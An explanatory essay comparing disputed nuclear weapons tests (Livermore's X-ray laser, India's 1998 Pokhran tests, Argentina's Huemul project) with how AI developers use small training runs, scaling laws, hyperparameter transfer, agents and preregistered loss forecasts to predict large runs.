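Teller also had powerful supporters. In July 1988, a week after GAO published its second report, Energy Secretary John Herrington visited Livermore and told reporters, "I put my money on Dr. Teller". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*, he did not want scientists disagreeing in public if it would damage the laboratory, and thought they should argue such matters out internally. Woodruff had been trying to argue his case inside the laboratory since 1983.

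Woodruff took six days to object to Teller's first letter, but his objection took almost four years to become public. More frequent nuclear tests would have shortened the argument about the beam's brightness but not that delay, because Woodruff already knew what he wanted to correct.

Funding was slow to fall after the disappointing test. The Department of Energy's spending on nuclear directed-energy weapons, which included the X-ray laser, peaked at $317 million in 1987, more than a year after the test, and fell to $67 million in 1992. The laser's share is classified. In the spring of 1992 the SDI office told Congress that it would request no more money for the work, and *Laser project zapped from SDI budget* (Stars and Stripes, 1992) reported that nobody had produced an X-ray laser weapon or established that one was feasible. The Department of Energy planned to keep a much smaller programme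 going to avoid "technological surprise". Underground tests of the lasers continued until American nuclear testing ended. *Divider, 30 years later* (Spivey, 2022) describes the final explosion, on 23 September 1992.

### An X-ray laser without a bomb

Livermore also built an X-ray laser that needed no nuclear explosion, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The laboratory had large lasers for fusion research, and Hecht explains that they could fire at a small target several times a day without destroying the measuring equipment. Even on Nova, the biggest of them, a shot cost about $30,000, a tiny fraction of the price of an underground test.

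The team's early targets proved too complex to make and test properly, so the physicists switched to a simpler kind. The first experiments with it showed no sign of laser action. They then doubled the pulse length, and on 13 July 1984 they saw a very strong signal. Their instrument could not identify its wavelengths, so they used a better instrument and found that the strongest wavelengths were not the ones they had expected. That October they presented the work at a physics meeting, where a Princeton group reported a comparable result from a smaller and cheaper laser.

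In an earlier case of a mistaken claim in this field, researchers at the University of Utah reported in July 1972 that they had made an X-ray laser by firing a laser at copper sulphate in unflavoured gelatin. Other laboratories could not reproduce the effect, outside researchers concluded that the Utah laser was too weak to produce it, and the excitement soon faded. Nobody has established what caused the spots on the Utah group's film.

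The bomb-driven project also had faulty instruments and surprising results, but it might wait years to repeat a measurement, and no university could check the answer. The comparison makes cheap experiments look somewhat better than they should, because nobody had promised that the laboratory laser would stop a Soviet attack, and its physicists were free to publish. Frequent tests and openness both contributed to the collapse of Utah's claim, and their effects cannot be separated here.

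### India's hydrogen bomb

India's dispute concerns a test it carried out on 11 May 1998, when it exploded three devices at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. Rajagopala Chidambaram, the physicist who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, gave the yields as 43 kilotons for a thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb, 12 kilotons for a fission bomb and 0.2 kilotons for a small third device. According to Physics Today (1998), he said his team had kept the hydrogen bomb's yield low to avoid damaging a village 5 kilometres away.

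Anyone with seismometers could check the total. Terry Wallace, a seismologist at the University of Arizona, made his estimates using records from 22 stations around the world. He published them that September, along with estimates for the tests Pakistan carried out later in May. The Los Angeles Times article *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated* compares his figures with the official ones.

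| Explosions in 1998 | Announced total | Wallace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| India, 11 May | about 55 kt | no more than 15 kt |
| India, 13 May | 0.8 kt | no signal detected |
| Pakistan, 28 May | 40–45 kt | 9–12 kt |
| Pakistan, 30 May | 15–18 kt | 4–6 kt |

Wallace challenged two governments' accounts of their secret weapons in only four months, and he needed neither government's permission. Specialists at Los Alamos and Princeton found the work convincing. Wallace also suggested that India had probably not exploded a hydrogen bomb, since 15 kilotons seemed too small for a full test of one. Other experts disagreed with this. Seismic waves reveal the size and location of an explosion but not the kind of bomb, and Ray Kidder, a former Livermore weapons designer, said that a thermonuclear device could have produced so small a yield.

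Even the yield is uncertain. Seismologists calculate it from the strength of the seismic signal, using a formula suited to the local rock, and the available formulas differ by more than a factor of four, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. Wallace's choice appears to lie near the low end. India's announced total for 11 May was a little under four times his upper estimate, so a formula from the high end could remove most of the discrepancy. Indian scientists have similarly argued that foreigners misjudged the geology of Pokhran. In Arms Control Wonk's *India's H Bomb Revisited* (2009), Jeffrey Lewis finds this unconvincing, partly because of data from India's 1974 test. Lewis also cites a 1998 press report that analysts in Livermore's Z Division, the intelligence unit Woodruff had moved to after giving up the X-ray laser, believed the fusion part of the device had failed.

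### Santhanam against Chidambaram

In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had led the test team from India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), supported the doubts, saying that the hydrogen bomb had yielded much less than the government claimed. DRDO ran the field instruments, while the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) designed the bombs. Santhanam (2009) set out the case in *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure*, written with Ashok Parthasarathi, a former adviser to Indira Gandhi.

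DRDO had written a report in 1998 that compared its seismic readings with BARC's predictions and explained why the readings were lower. Late that year the national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, called a meeting with both organisations and the chiefs of the armed services. After a long argument neither side had changed its position, and by Santhanam's account Mishra then took a "voice vote", although the service chiefs were not equipped to judge yields. Mishra concluded that the government would stand by Chidambaram.

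*'Fizzle' claim for thermonuclear test refuted* (Varadarajan, 2009) reports a former senior official's different account of the meeting. The official said BARC's experts showed there that faulty instruments had led DRDO to underestimate the yields, and that radioactivity in the rock was the decisive evidence. The official also said DRDO's experts had not known the secret designs. Santhanam replied that he knew the core designs in detail from key BARC scientists.

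Much of Santhanam's evidence was visible on the ground. The fission bomb had left a crater 25 metres across. The hydrogen bomb, supposedly much larger, had left no crater, and its shaft and the frame above it survived. He put the fission bomb at 25 kilotons and argued that a hydrogen bomb of 50 kilotons should have made a crater almost 70 metres wide. The missing crater is stronger evidence than the 70-metre figure, which is doubtful. By the simple rule that a crater's width grows with the cube root of the yield, doubling the yield would widen a 25-metre crater only to about 31 metres.

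In a presentation reported by The Hindu, Chidambaram answered that the two bombs had exploded in different kinds of rock and that BARC's simulations accounted for what people saw. He said he could not understand which scaling rule Santhanam had used. He gave the yields as 45 kilotons for the hydrogen bomb and 15, not 25, for the fission bomb. He also said that specialists from the two organisations had agreed in 1998 to discard DRDO's readings as anomalous, but Santhanam's side gave a different account of that agreement.

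Chidambaram's best evidence came from drilled rock samples, in which BARC's scientists had found two radioactive isotopes that energetic neutrons from fusion tend to produce. They had calculated a yield of 50 kilotons, give or take 10, from the radioactivity and the size of the underground cavity. Santhanam objected that traces of the same isotopes also occur in an ordinary fission reactor. Chidambaram accepted this but said that the samples contained significant amounts. He added that one of the isotopes was many times more plentiful, relative to a common fission product, at the hydrogen bomb's site than at the fission bomb's.

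If those measurements are right, some fusion occurred, but they do not show how much. P. K. Iyengar, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had estimated that the fusion fuel burned only partially, perhaps by less than 10 per cent. A partial burn would leave the same isotopes in smaller quantities. Chidambaram replied that Iyengar could not calculate this without knowing the composition of the device. Chidambaram was right, but because the composition is secret, outsiders cannot verify the official figure either, although BARC has published some of its data in scientific journals.

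Both sides had reasons to favor their own account, so their motives don't help to decide between them. Chidambaram was defending his own test. Santhanam and Iyengar wanted India to resume testing, and a failed hydrogen bomb was an argument for doing so. Santhanam had supported the official line for years. Varadarajan recalls a 2003 article in which Santhanam wrote that the tests had largely removed India's nuclear asymmetry with China.

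Outside seismology, DRDO's instruments and the missing crater all suggest that the yield fell short, so Santhanam is probably right about that. But this is not certain, because most of the evidence depends on how shock waves travel through the same rock, whose properties are disputed, and the records that might settle the matter belong to the organisation whose work is in question. India has not tested since 1998. Another test of the same design could show whether it works and make the argument about 1998 much less important. China's second thermonuclear weapon test also fizzled, according to Arms Control Wonk, but China continued testing, so the failure did not leave its capability in doubt for decades. Santhanam complained that the Indian device had still not become a usable weapon after 11 years, while Anil Kakodkar, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, insisted that India could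 build weapons of up to 200 kilotons and needed no more tests.

### Perón's fusion reactor

An inflated claim can also survive when experiments are easy to repeat. In 1949 Argentina began building a secret laboratory on Huemul, an island in a Patagonian lake, for the physicist Ronald Richter, who had promised President Juan Perón power from nuclear fusion. ITER's *Proyecto Huemul* puts the cost at close to 250 million of today's euros. On 16 February 1951 Richter's team reported that hydrogen fed into an electric arc had become hot enough to fuse, and that they had detected the reactions with a Geiger counter. Perón announced the result on 24 March, according to *Argentina Atomic Power. 70 years after the most spectacular announcement*.

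Scientists abroad dismissed the claim fairly quickly, but their opinion had little effect on the island, where Richter controlled the apparatus and had the president's support. He could run an electric arc whenever he liked, so a lack of tests did not delay the claim's rejection there. The delay arose because other physicists needed access to the building to check his work.

Colonel González, the officer who oversaw the project, grew uneasy when no results appeared. Puglisi writes that González consulted the physicist Enrique Gaviola and then formed a review commission, whose members expressed great doubts about the work. But González resigned after a bitter argument with Richter, and in 1952 Pedro Iraolagoitía, a naval officer who had been Perón's aide, replaced him. That September a commission that included the physicist José Antonio Balseiro visited the island, watched Richter's demonstrations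 and found no evidence of fusion. By December there were unconfirmed reports that the government had dismissed all 300 workers and arrested Richter, according to Physics Today's *End of a Project* (1953).

Those reports came about 20 months after Perón's announcement, although physicists who could inspect the equipment needed only days to see what was wrong. Huemul's inspectors had a great advantage over Woodruff because the people who sent them wanted an answer and were prepared to shut the project down when they got it.

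## How do AI developers try out ideas before a full training run?

Developers of large language models test most new ideas on models that take thousands of times less computation to train than the one they plan to release. *MAI-Thinking-1*, a 2026 technical report from Microsoft AI, describes how the laboratory did this for MAI-Base-1, the fifth generation of its design. The full-scale run used 8,192 Nvidia chips to train the model to predict 30 trillion tokens, which are words and fragments of words. This stage, called pretraining, is the first and usually the longest part of training.

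### The arithmetic of a training run

Engineers judge pretraining by the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. Lower is better. On the usual scale, a loss of 2.6 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 7 per cent. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used scaling law for the loss, which in simpler letters is:

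loss = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, which remains however large the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks with more parameters and the third with more training data. Researchers find the five constants by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to the results.

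In an invented example, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of 2.6, which is the sum of an irreducible error of 1.7, a parameter term of 0.4 and a data term of 0.5. If both exponents are 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the parameter term, because 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2, and the loss would fall to 2.4. Ten times as much data would bring the loss to 2.35, and doing both would bring it to 2.15. With only 20 billion tokens, no model of any size could get below 2.2. This is why developers usually increase parameters and data together.

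Training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is about 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Training the billion-parameter model therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸, a hundredth as much. Both examples use 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb that *Fluid Intelligence* (2025), a paper on AI in fluid dynamics, traces to a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues.

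MAI-Base-1 is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 35 billion of them for each token, so the formula takes the smaller number. This gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 50,000 times as much as the billion-parameter example. The computation would take about 18 days if the chips ran at a fifth of their rated speed, a fraction that Microsoft AI's later training runs exceeded. Preparation took much longer, but the engineers still got their results far sooner than the designers of an instrumented nuclear test did.

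### From a small model to the full run

A researcher who believes that more scientific text would improve a model first runs an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one ingredient to measure its effect. Microsoft AI's engineers test a new data source by training a small model from scratch on a mixture in which that source supplies half the text. They then measure the model's loss on nearly 40 test sets, which cover code, science, mathematics, general knowledge and other languages.

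The engineers mostly use private tests, because the answers to public ones leak into training data. They measure loss instead of exam scores partly because small models often cannot handle a multiple-choice format, even when they have learned the material. Coding counts for half of the combined score, so the ranking of ideas depends partly on the laboratory's priorities.

With the same chips, software and settings, the training system produces an identical model every time, down to the last bit. This helps engineers trace a different result to the change they made. But an exact repeat reuses the random starting values, so it cannot show whether a small improvement was luck.

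Microsoft AI reports that the apparent benefits of new designs and data often diminish as compute grows, so its engineers use a scaling ladder, a series of runs of increasing size, to see whether an improvement persists. The ladder has eight model sizes, from 365 million to about 36 billion active parameters. The engineers train several of the smaller sizes with the change, keeping tokens per parameter constant, and compare the resulting curve with the existing design's. At 100 tokens per parameter, the four smallest runs together would need less than a thousandth of the compute of the full-scale run.

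Most architecture experiments on the ladder use 100 to 200 training tokens per parameter, while the full-scale run used about 860. The full-scale run used more because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to serve to customers. The engineers therefore have to extrapolate to a longer training run as well as a larger model.

Developers express the result as an efficiency gain, which is the compute the existing design would need to reach the new design's loss, divided by the compute the new design used. A gain of 1.3 means the existing design would need 30 per cent more compute. In the invented example above, 30 per cent more compute, split between parameters and data, would lower the loss only from 2.6 to about 2.57. A valuable idea can therefore change the loss so little that someone measuring carelessly could miss it.

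An agreed formula leaves less room for disputes like the one between Teller and Woodruff over whether a test showed "quantitative" or "qualitative" agreement. Someone still has to judge whether the formula should measure computation or training time. Microsoft AI's design alternates mixture-of-experts layers with ordinary ones. The engineers compared it with a version that used experts in every layer, which scored 1.03 when they counted FLOP but only 0.82 when they counted training time on their own chips. They kept the alternating design.

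Another laboratory, Inclusion AI, tests ideas on a fixed set of five model sizes, from 500 million to 8 billion parameters, which it calls a wind tunnel. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), by the laboratory's Ling Team, estimates that testing an idea this way takes about 1 per cent of the compute of a full-scale run. The five runs together use 35 per cent as much compute as the team's older method, which trained one 16-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. They also show whether a benefit grows or fades with size. The team used them to choose features for a model with a trillion parameters.

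Researchers also have to check small-scale results on larger models, as *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out. Microsoft AI's engineers did this for scientific text while working on an earlier generation of their model. They trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each of two data mixtures, one with extra science and mathematics and the other about half code, using about 20 trillion tokens.

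In the small experiments, the science-heavy mixture did better on a science test. It also led early in the large trial, but the code-heavy mixture overtook it about midway and finished ahead on the same test. The engineers suspect that two sources in the science-heavy mixture were the cause, because they were good but repetitive and so helped a larger model less.

Each of these trials took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the compute formula. Together they used nearly 90 per cent as much compute as the eventual full-scale run, so by this stage the laboratory was no longer learning from small experiments. The engineers had planned the trials partly to study later training, so not all of that compute went towards the one question about data.

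The engineers then changed how they chose the data. They divided it into about ten categories and alternately adjusted the proportions within a category and the balance among categories. They repeated no source more than eight times. Finally they trained a few promising mixtures with about 2.8 times as much compute as in the search, and this time the mixture that had done best in the search did best again. The final mixture was 55 per cent code, 16 per cent science and technology and 5 per cent mathematics, with web pages, books and other documents making up the rest.

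They committed to the run of 30 trillion tokens only after that. The loss jumped several times early on, mainly on code, but recovered without anyone intervening. Unlike a nuclear explosion, a full-scale run can be stopped partway through if engineers see it going wrong.

### How settings carry over to larger models

Every run in a ladder also needs suitable hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. If it is too low, the model learns slowly, and if it is too high, training can break down.

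The best learning rate for a small model may be wrong for a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Tensor Programs V* by widening a simple network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten, and the rate that suited the narrowest network gave very bad results in the widest. Searching for the right rate at full scale would mean repeating the most expensive run many times.

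Each unit adds up signals from every unit in the previous layer. At the start of training the parameters are random, so many of the signals cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of the width. A training step changes the parameters in a coordinated way, so the changes reinforce one another and their combined effect can grow in proportion to the width. A step size that works in a narrow network may therefore be far too large in a wide one.

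Maximal update parametrization corrects for this by adjusting the starting values and learning rates of different layers as the width changes, so that a training step has a similar effect on each layer at any width. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the method halves the learning rate of the inner layers when the width doubles. Engineers can then tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters, copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining the large model.

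The original method did not cover changes in training length or batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment), which engineers also make when moving from a small run to a large one. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) found that the best settings changed with both, and added rules to compensate. They tuned a 50-million-parameter model on 1.6 billion tokens and used the settings without further tuning in a run with about 600 times the compute.

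The settings worked at the larger scale, but they helped less. Tuning each part of the small model separately had made training 2.3 times faster than using the same settings throughout. In the larger run, training was 1.32 times faster. That run used about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. This is roughly 1/20,000 of the compute used for MAI-Base-1, so the run is limited evidence about full-scale training.

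Engineers can also let the best settings change with scale and fit a scaling law to them. The Ling Team ran nearly a thousand experiments of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP each. They found that the best learning rate fell and the best batch size rose as compute grew, and they extended those trends to their trillion-parameter model. That model has 51 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage, so the extrapolation again covered a factor of about 20,000 in compute. Even if every experiment had been the maximum size, together they would have used only about 5 per cent as much compute as that stage.

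Both methods may work partly because large models are less sensitive to their settings. Lourie and colleagues tried many random settings on models of different sizes. The share that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent at 134 million. They tested models only up to 268 million parameters, but if the trend continues, a full-scale run can still work well with settings that are slightly wrong.

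The same finding shows that small experiments can mislead when they are poorly tuned. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A team that tunes too little may reject a good idea because its settings were poor. A researcher can also make a mediocre idea look good, perhaps without intending to, by tuning it more carefully than the design it competes with. Thorough tuning is practical at this scale, since a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one chip, but researchers have to make sure that both designs get it.

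### The cost of experimentation

Developers do many small runs because they are cheap. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a March 2026 study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how three companies divided their spending on computing for research and development. It defines "final training runs" as the runs that produced released models, including the training that follows pretraining.

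| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Spent on other R&D per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each released model and converted it to dollars. They assumed that a chip cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and that pretraining ran at 15 to 35 per cent of the chip's peak speed. To allow for the delay between research and release, they matched each period of spending with models released one quarter later. The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024.

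These percentages are rough estimates. The extremes of the price and utilisation ranges alone differ by a factor of almost five, so Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations to see how much the answer varied. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. Even if final runs had cost twice the central estimate at all three companies, they would still have taken less than half of the money.

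The estimates measure spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, because jobs fail and machines stand idle while researchers decide what to do next. If OpenAI's other research had run at half the efficiency of its final runs, the final runs would have accounted for about 18 per cent of the FLOP. Some of the remaining money paid for generating training data, basic research and large models that the companies never released, rather than for small-scale experiments.

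OpenAI's share may have changed since 2024, because the company now spends far more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though that total covers more than research.

At $2 an hour and 25 per cent utilisation, Denain and Wu's method puts the cost of the billion-parameter run described above at roughly $270. That is less than a hundredth of the price of a shot on Livermore's Nova laser, and an even smaller fraction of the price of an underground nuclear test. On the same assumptions, a pretraining run the size of MAI-Base-1's would cost about $14 million.

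Each small experiment is therefore cheap, but all the experiments together cost more than the final runs. A nuclear programme had to choose a few tests well, while an AI laboratory has to decide which of thousands of possible experiments to run on its chips. A year of badly chosen experiments can waste more money than one failed full-scale run, and the waste is harder to notice because no single experiment costs much.

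A company behind the leaders might avoid some of this expense by copying what already works. Denain and Wu looked for signs that such companies spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai spends about the same share as OpenAI did, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

### AI agents that run experiments

AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, now do much of the work of running experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. That month, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown, so agents may not account for the whole increase. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's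 *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

Agents write code, start and monitor training runs, and find out why runs crash. People still choose most of the questions. High-level planning makes up a very small part of the agents' output at OpenAI, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

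*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's attempt to measure how much of its research its Claude models lead. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. It led about 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, compared with less than 1 per cent in February, and did none of it entirely without people. The estimate uses about 15,000 tasks from internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude examined how staff had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each task was, so the estimate depends on Claude's judgement of its own contribution.

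Agents do best when they have a goal and a quick way to measure progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small model. In May 2025 the best Claude model made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 a newer model made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

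Choosing and interpreting experiments is harder. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The best models were much better than the rest at choosing experiments, carrying them out carefully and interpreting noisy results. None of them found a fundamentally new method, though they all worked without internet access.

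In another Anthropic project, Claude agents designed every experiment. People chose the problem, whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rules. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. Their result did not carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products.

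## How accurately do small training runs predict a large one?

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast the final loss of GPT-4, then its most capable model, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The company fitted a scaling law to the small models' losses on a private collection of code, and GPT-4's loss fell very close to the curve. OpenAI said it made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. But it published the forecast and the outcome together after training finished, so outsiders could not verify that the forecast came first.

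The Marin project trains language models in public, sharing its code, data and a live view of the loss. David Hall and Percy Liang created it at Stanford University in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit. Before launching a run of about 10²³ FLOP in spring 2026, the team published a predicted loss of 2.252, according to Liang's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026). The model was a mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token, and it trained on a trillion tokens.

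The run's final loss was lower than predicted. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the result was within 1 per cent of the prediction, so the loss must have been between about 2.23 and 2.252.

### Why it matters that the forecast came first

Fitting a scaling law requires choosing which runs to include, which formula to use and which text to measure the loss on, and reasonable choices can lead to different forecasts. A researcher who already knows the large run's result can often find a combination that would have predicted it, perhaps without realizing they are searching for one. A forecast dated before the large run ends prevents this and makes it harder to announce only the forecasts that came true.

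Marin's team has accurately forecast the results of three training runs at about 10²³ FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of the compute that Microsoft AI used for MAI-Base-1. The most accurate forecast was for Delphi, a series of dense models. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of these models, reports that the team forecast the loss of the largest, with 25 billion parameters, to within 0.2 per cent, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. The other two forecasts were for mixture-of-experts models, the one with 129 billion parameters and a later one called Snowball. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that both finished within 1 per cent of their target.

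The forecast for Marin's next model was a looser test. This model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and trained on 18 trillion tokens. Training takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 25 times as much as the earlier runs. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the team again extrapolated from runs 300 times smaller, but calls the forecast a lower bound on performance because the engineers intended to keep improving the model during training.

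In early September Hall wrote that the run was matching the predictions. The run finished on 5 November, nearly four weeks ahead of the announced date, and the team had changed the data mixture during training. Such changes may well be good engineering, but they weaken the test of the predictions. If a model does better than the forecast after engineers improve it midway, the improvement may have hidden an error in the scaling law.

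The team also chose a design that it expected to be predictable. Larry Dial, who led the model's design, writes that a major departure from the two earlier mixture-of-experts models would have meant giving up the evidence that they trained smoothly, so a new feature had to offer more to be included. This was sensible for a small organisation with one large run, but it means that Marin's record is better evidence about cautious designs than about daring ones.

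### What a 1 per cent error is worth

The loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a small reduction takes much more compute. An error of 1 per cent in the loss is therefore more serious than it sounds next to the 25 per cent error in yield that American weapons designers tolerated.

The invented billion-parameter model from the previous section had a loss of 2.6, of which 1.7 was irreducible. If its developers increased parameters and data together, they would need about 22 per cent more compute to lower the loss by 1 per cent. An error of 0.2 per cent in the forecast loss therefore corresponds to about 4 per cent of the compute. Developers care about ideas that save 30 per cent of compute, and a 1 per cent error is equivalent to most of the saving from such an idea.

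In the same invented example, 300 times the compute would reduce the model's loss from 2.6 to about 2.08. A forecast that was 1 per cent too high would still have predicted about 96 per cent of the improvement. That is accurate enough to help developers decide whether a large run is worth paying for, and to notice partway through that something has gone wrong.

Separate forecasts from small training runs are too imprecise for choosing between two similar designs. Engineers usually train both designs at the same sizes and compare them directly, which helps because many errors affect both and cancel out. The remaining errors affect the two designs differently, or affect small models differently from large ones.

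### Kaplan against Hoffmann

Errors of the latter kind misled much of the field. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, used scaling laws to work out how a developer should use more compute. They concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute.

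If compute grows a thousandfold, Kaplan's advice leads to a model about five times larger than Hoffmann's advice does, trained on less than a fifth as much data. Lourie and colleagues note that, as a result, developers trained early large models on too little text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with the later rule of thumb of 20.

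DeepMind tested the new advice at full scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed the company's earlier model Gopher, which used roughly the same compute but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Both the old and new recommendations came from small experiments, and this large run did much to convince people that the new one was right.

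Researchers took two more years to explain the disagreement. Lourie and colleagues credit Porian and others (2024) with tracing it to choices of method, including whether to count embeddings as parameters, how long to warm up the learning rate, and whether to tune hyperparameters separately for each model size. Pearce and Song showed the same year that such choices matter most in small models.

A language model's embedding table holds a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a network 512 units wide, the table has about 26 million parameters. Eight layers of an ordinary network of that width have about 25 million, so including the table roughly doubles the model's parameter count. In a network as large as GPT-3, the embedding table would account for about 0.35 per cent of the parameters, so including it would barely change the total.

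The warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually from near zero, has a similar effect. If it lasts a fixed number of steps, it can take up much of a short run and almost none of a long one, so small models look worse than they should.

These errors were concentrated among the smaller models, so they changed the curve's slope, which mattered more the further a researcher extrapolated. An error that affected every model equally would only have moved the curve up or down. More runs with the same method would have had the same bias, like the invented tests with a shared flaw.

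### How small can a useful experiment be?

Many researchers concluded that only fairly large experiments are trustworthy. A literature survey that Lourie and colleagues cite found many scaling laws hard to reproduce and judged those based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer unreliable. In their own October 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues argue that poor tuning usually causes these problems and that researchers can find scaling laws in much smaller models.

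The researchers fitted laws to models with between 4 million and 34 million parameters, checked them on models with 67 million and 134 million, and then tested them on a held-out size, 268 million. A law emerged gradually as they tried more hyperparameter settings per size. With 4 settings they could see no law, and with 16 the losses were still too noisy for a reliable estimate. With 64 a law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 the result was accurate.

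This is less surprising given the shares of good settings, which are 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters and 28.1 per cent at 134 million. On the smaller model, someone who tries four settings has a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one good one, and someone who tries 16 has a 73 per cent chance. On the larger model, four tries give the same 73 per cent chance. A researcher who tries four settings at every size will therefore usually see the larger models perform near their best and the small ones fall well short of theirs.

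Even the "good" settings are only roughly right. Lourie and colleagues counted a result as close if it was within 0.1 bits per character of the best. If a token averages four characters, that is about 0.28 nats per token, the unit used for the losses above. This margin is eight times the improvement from the idea equivalent to 30 per cent more compute, which is why hundreds of settings are needed.

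Larger models are also easier to tune because fewer independent changes to their hyperparameters affect the loss much near the best combination. Lourie and colleagues estimate the number of such changes, or the effective number of hyperparameters, from the spread of results, and find that it drops towards one as models grow. By their formula, quadrupling the number of random trials divides the expected error by 16 when the effective number is one, but only by two when it is four.

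Other choices of method mattered less than tuning. Six ways of counting parameters all produced a reasonable scaling law. Gradually lowering the learning rate during training cut the law's squared error on the test models by 98 per cent, but the law was already visible without it.

The result on counting can be consistent with the explanation of the dispute between Kaplan and Hoffmann. Lourie and colleagues asked how well a law predicts the loss, and several formulas with slightly different exponents can fit the same losses well. The best split between parameters and data is more sensitive to those differences because it depends on the exponents.

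### An old argument about normalisation

To show what careful small experiments can do, Lourie and colleagues took up a question that had occupied the field for nearly three years: where to put the normalisation layers in a transformer, the network design behind modern language models. These layers rescale the signals passing through the network to keep them within a workable range. The original 2017 design put them after each block's output joins the main stream of signals (post-norm). In 2018 other researchers moved them ahead of each block (pre-norm). An influential 2019 study favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation with plenty of data. A theoretical analysis finally settled the question in favour of pre-norm in 2020.

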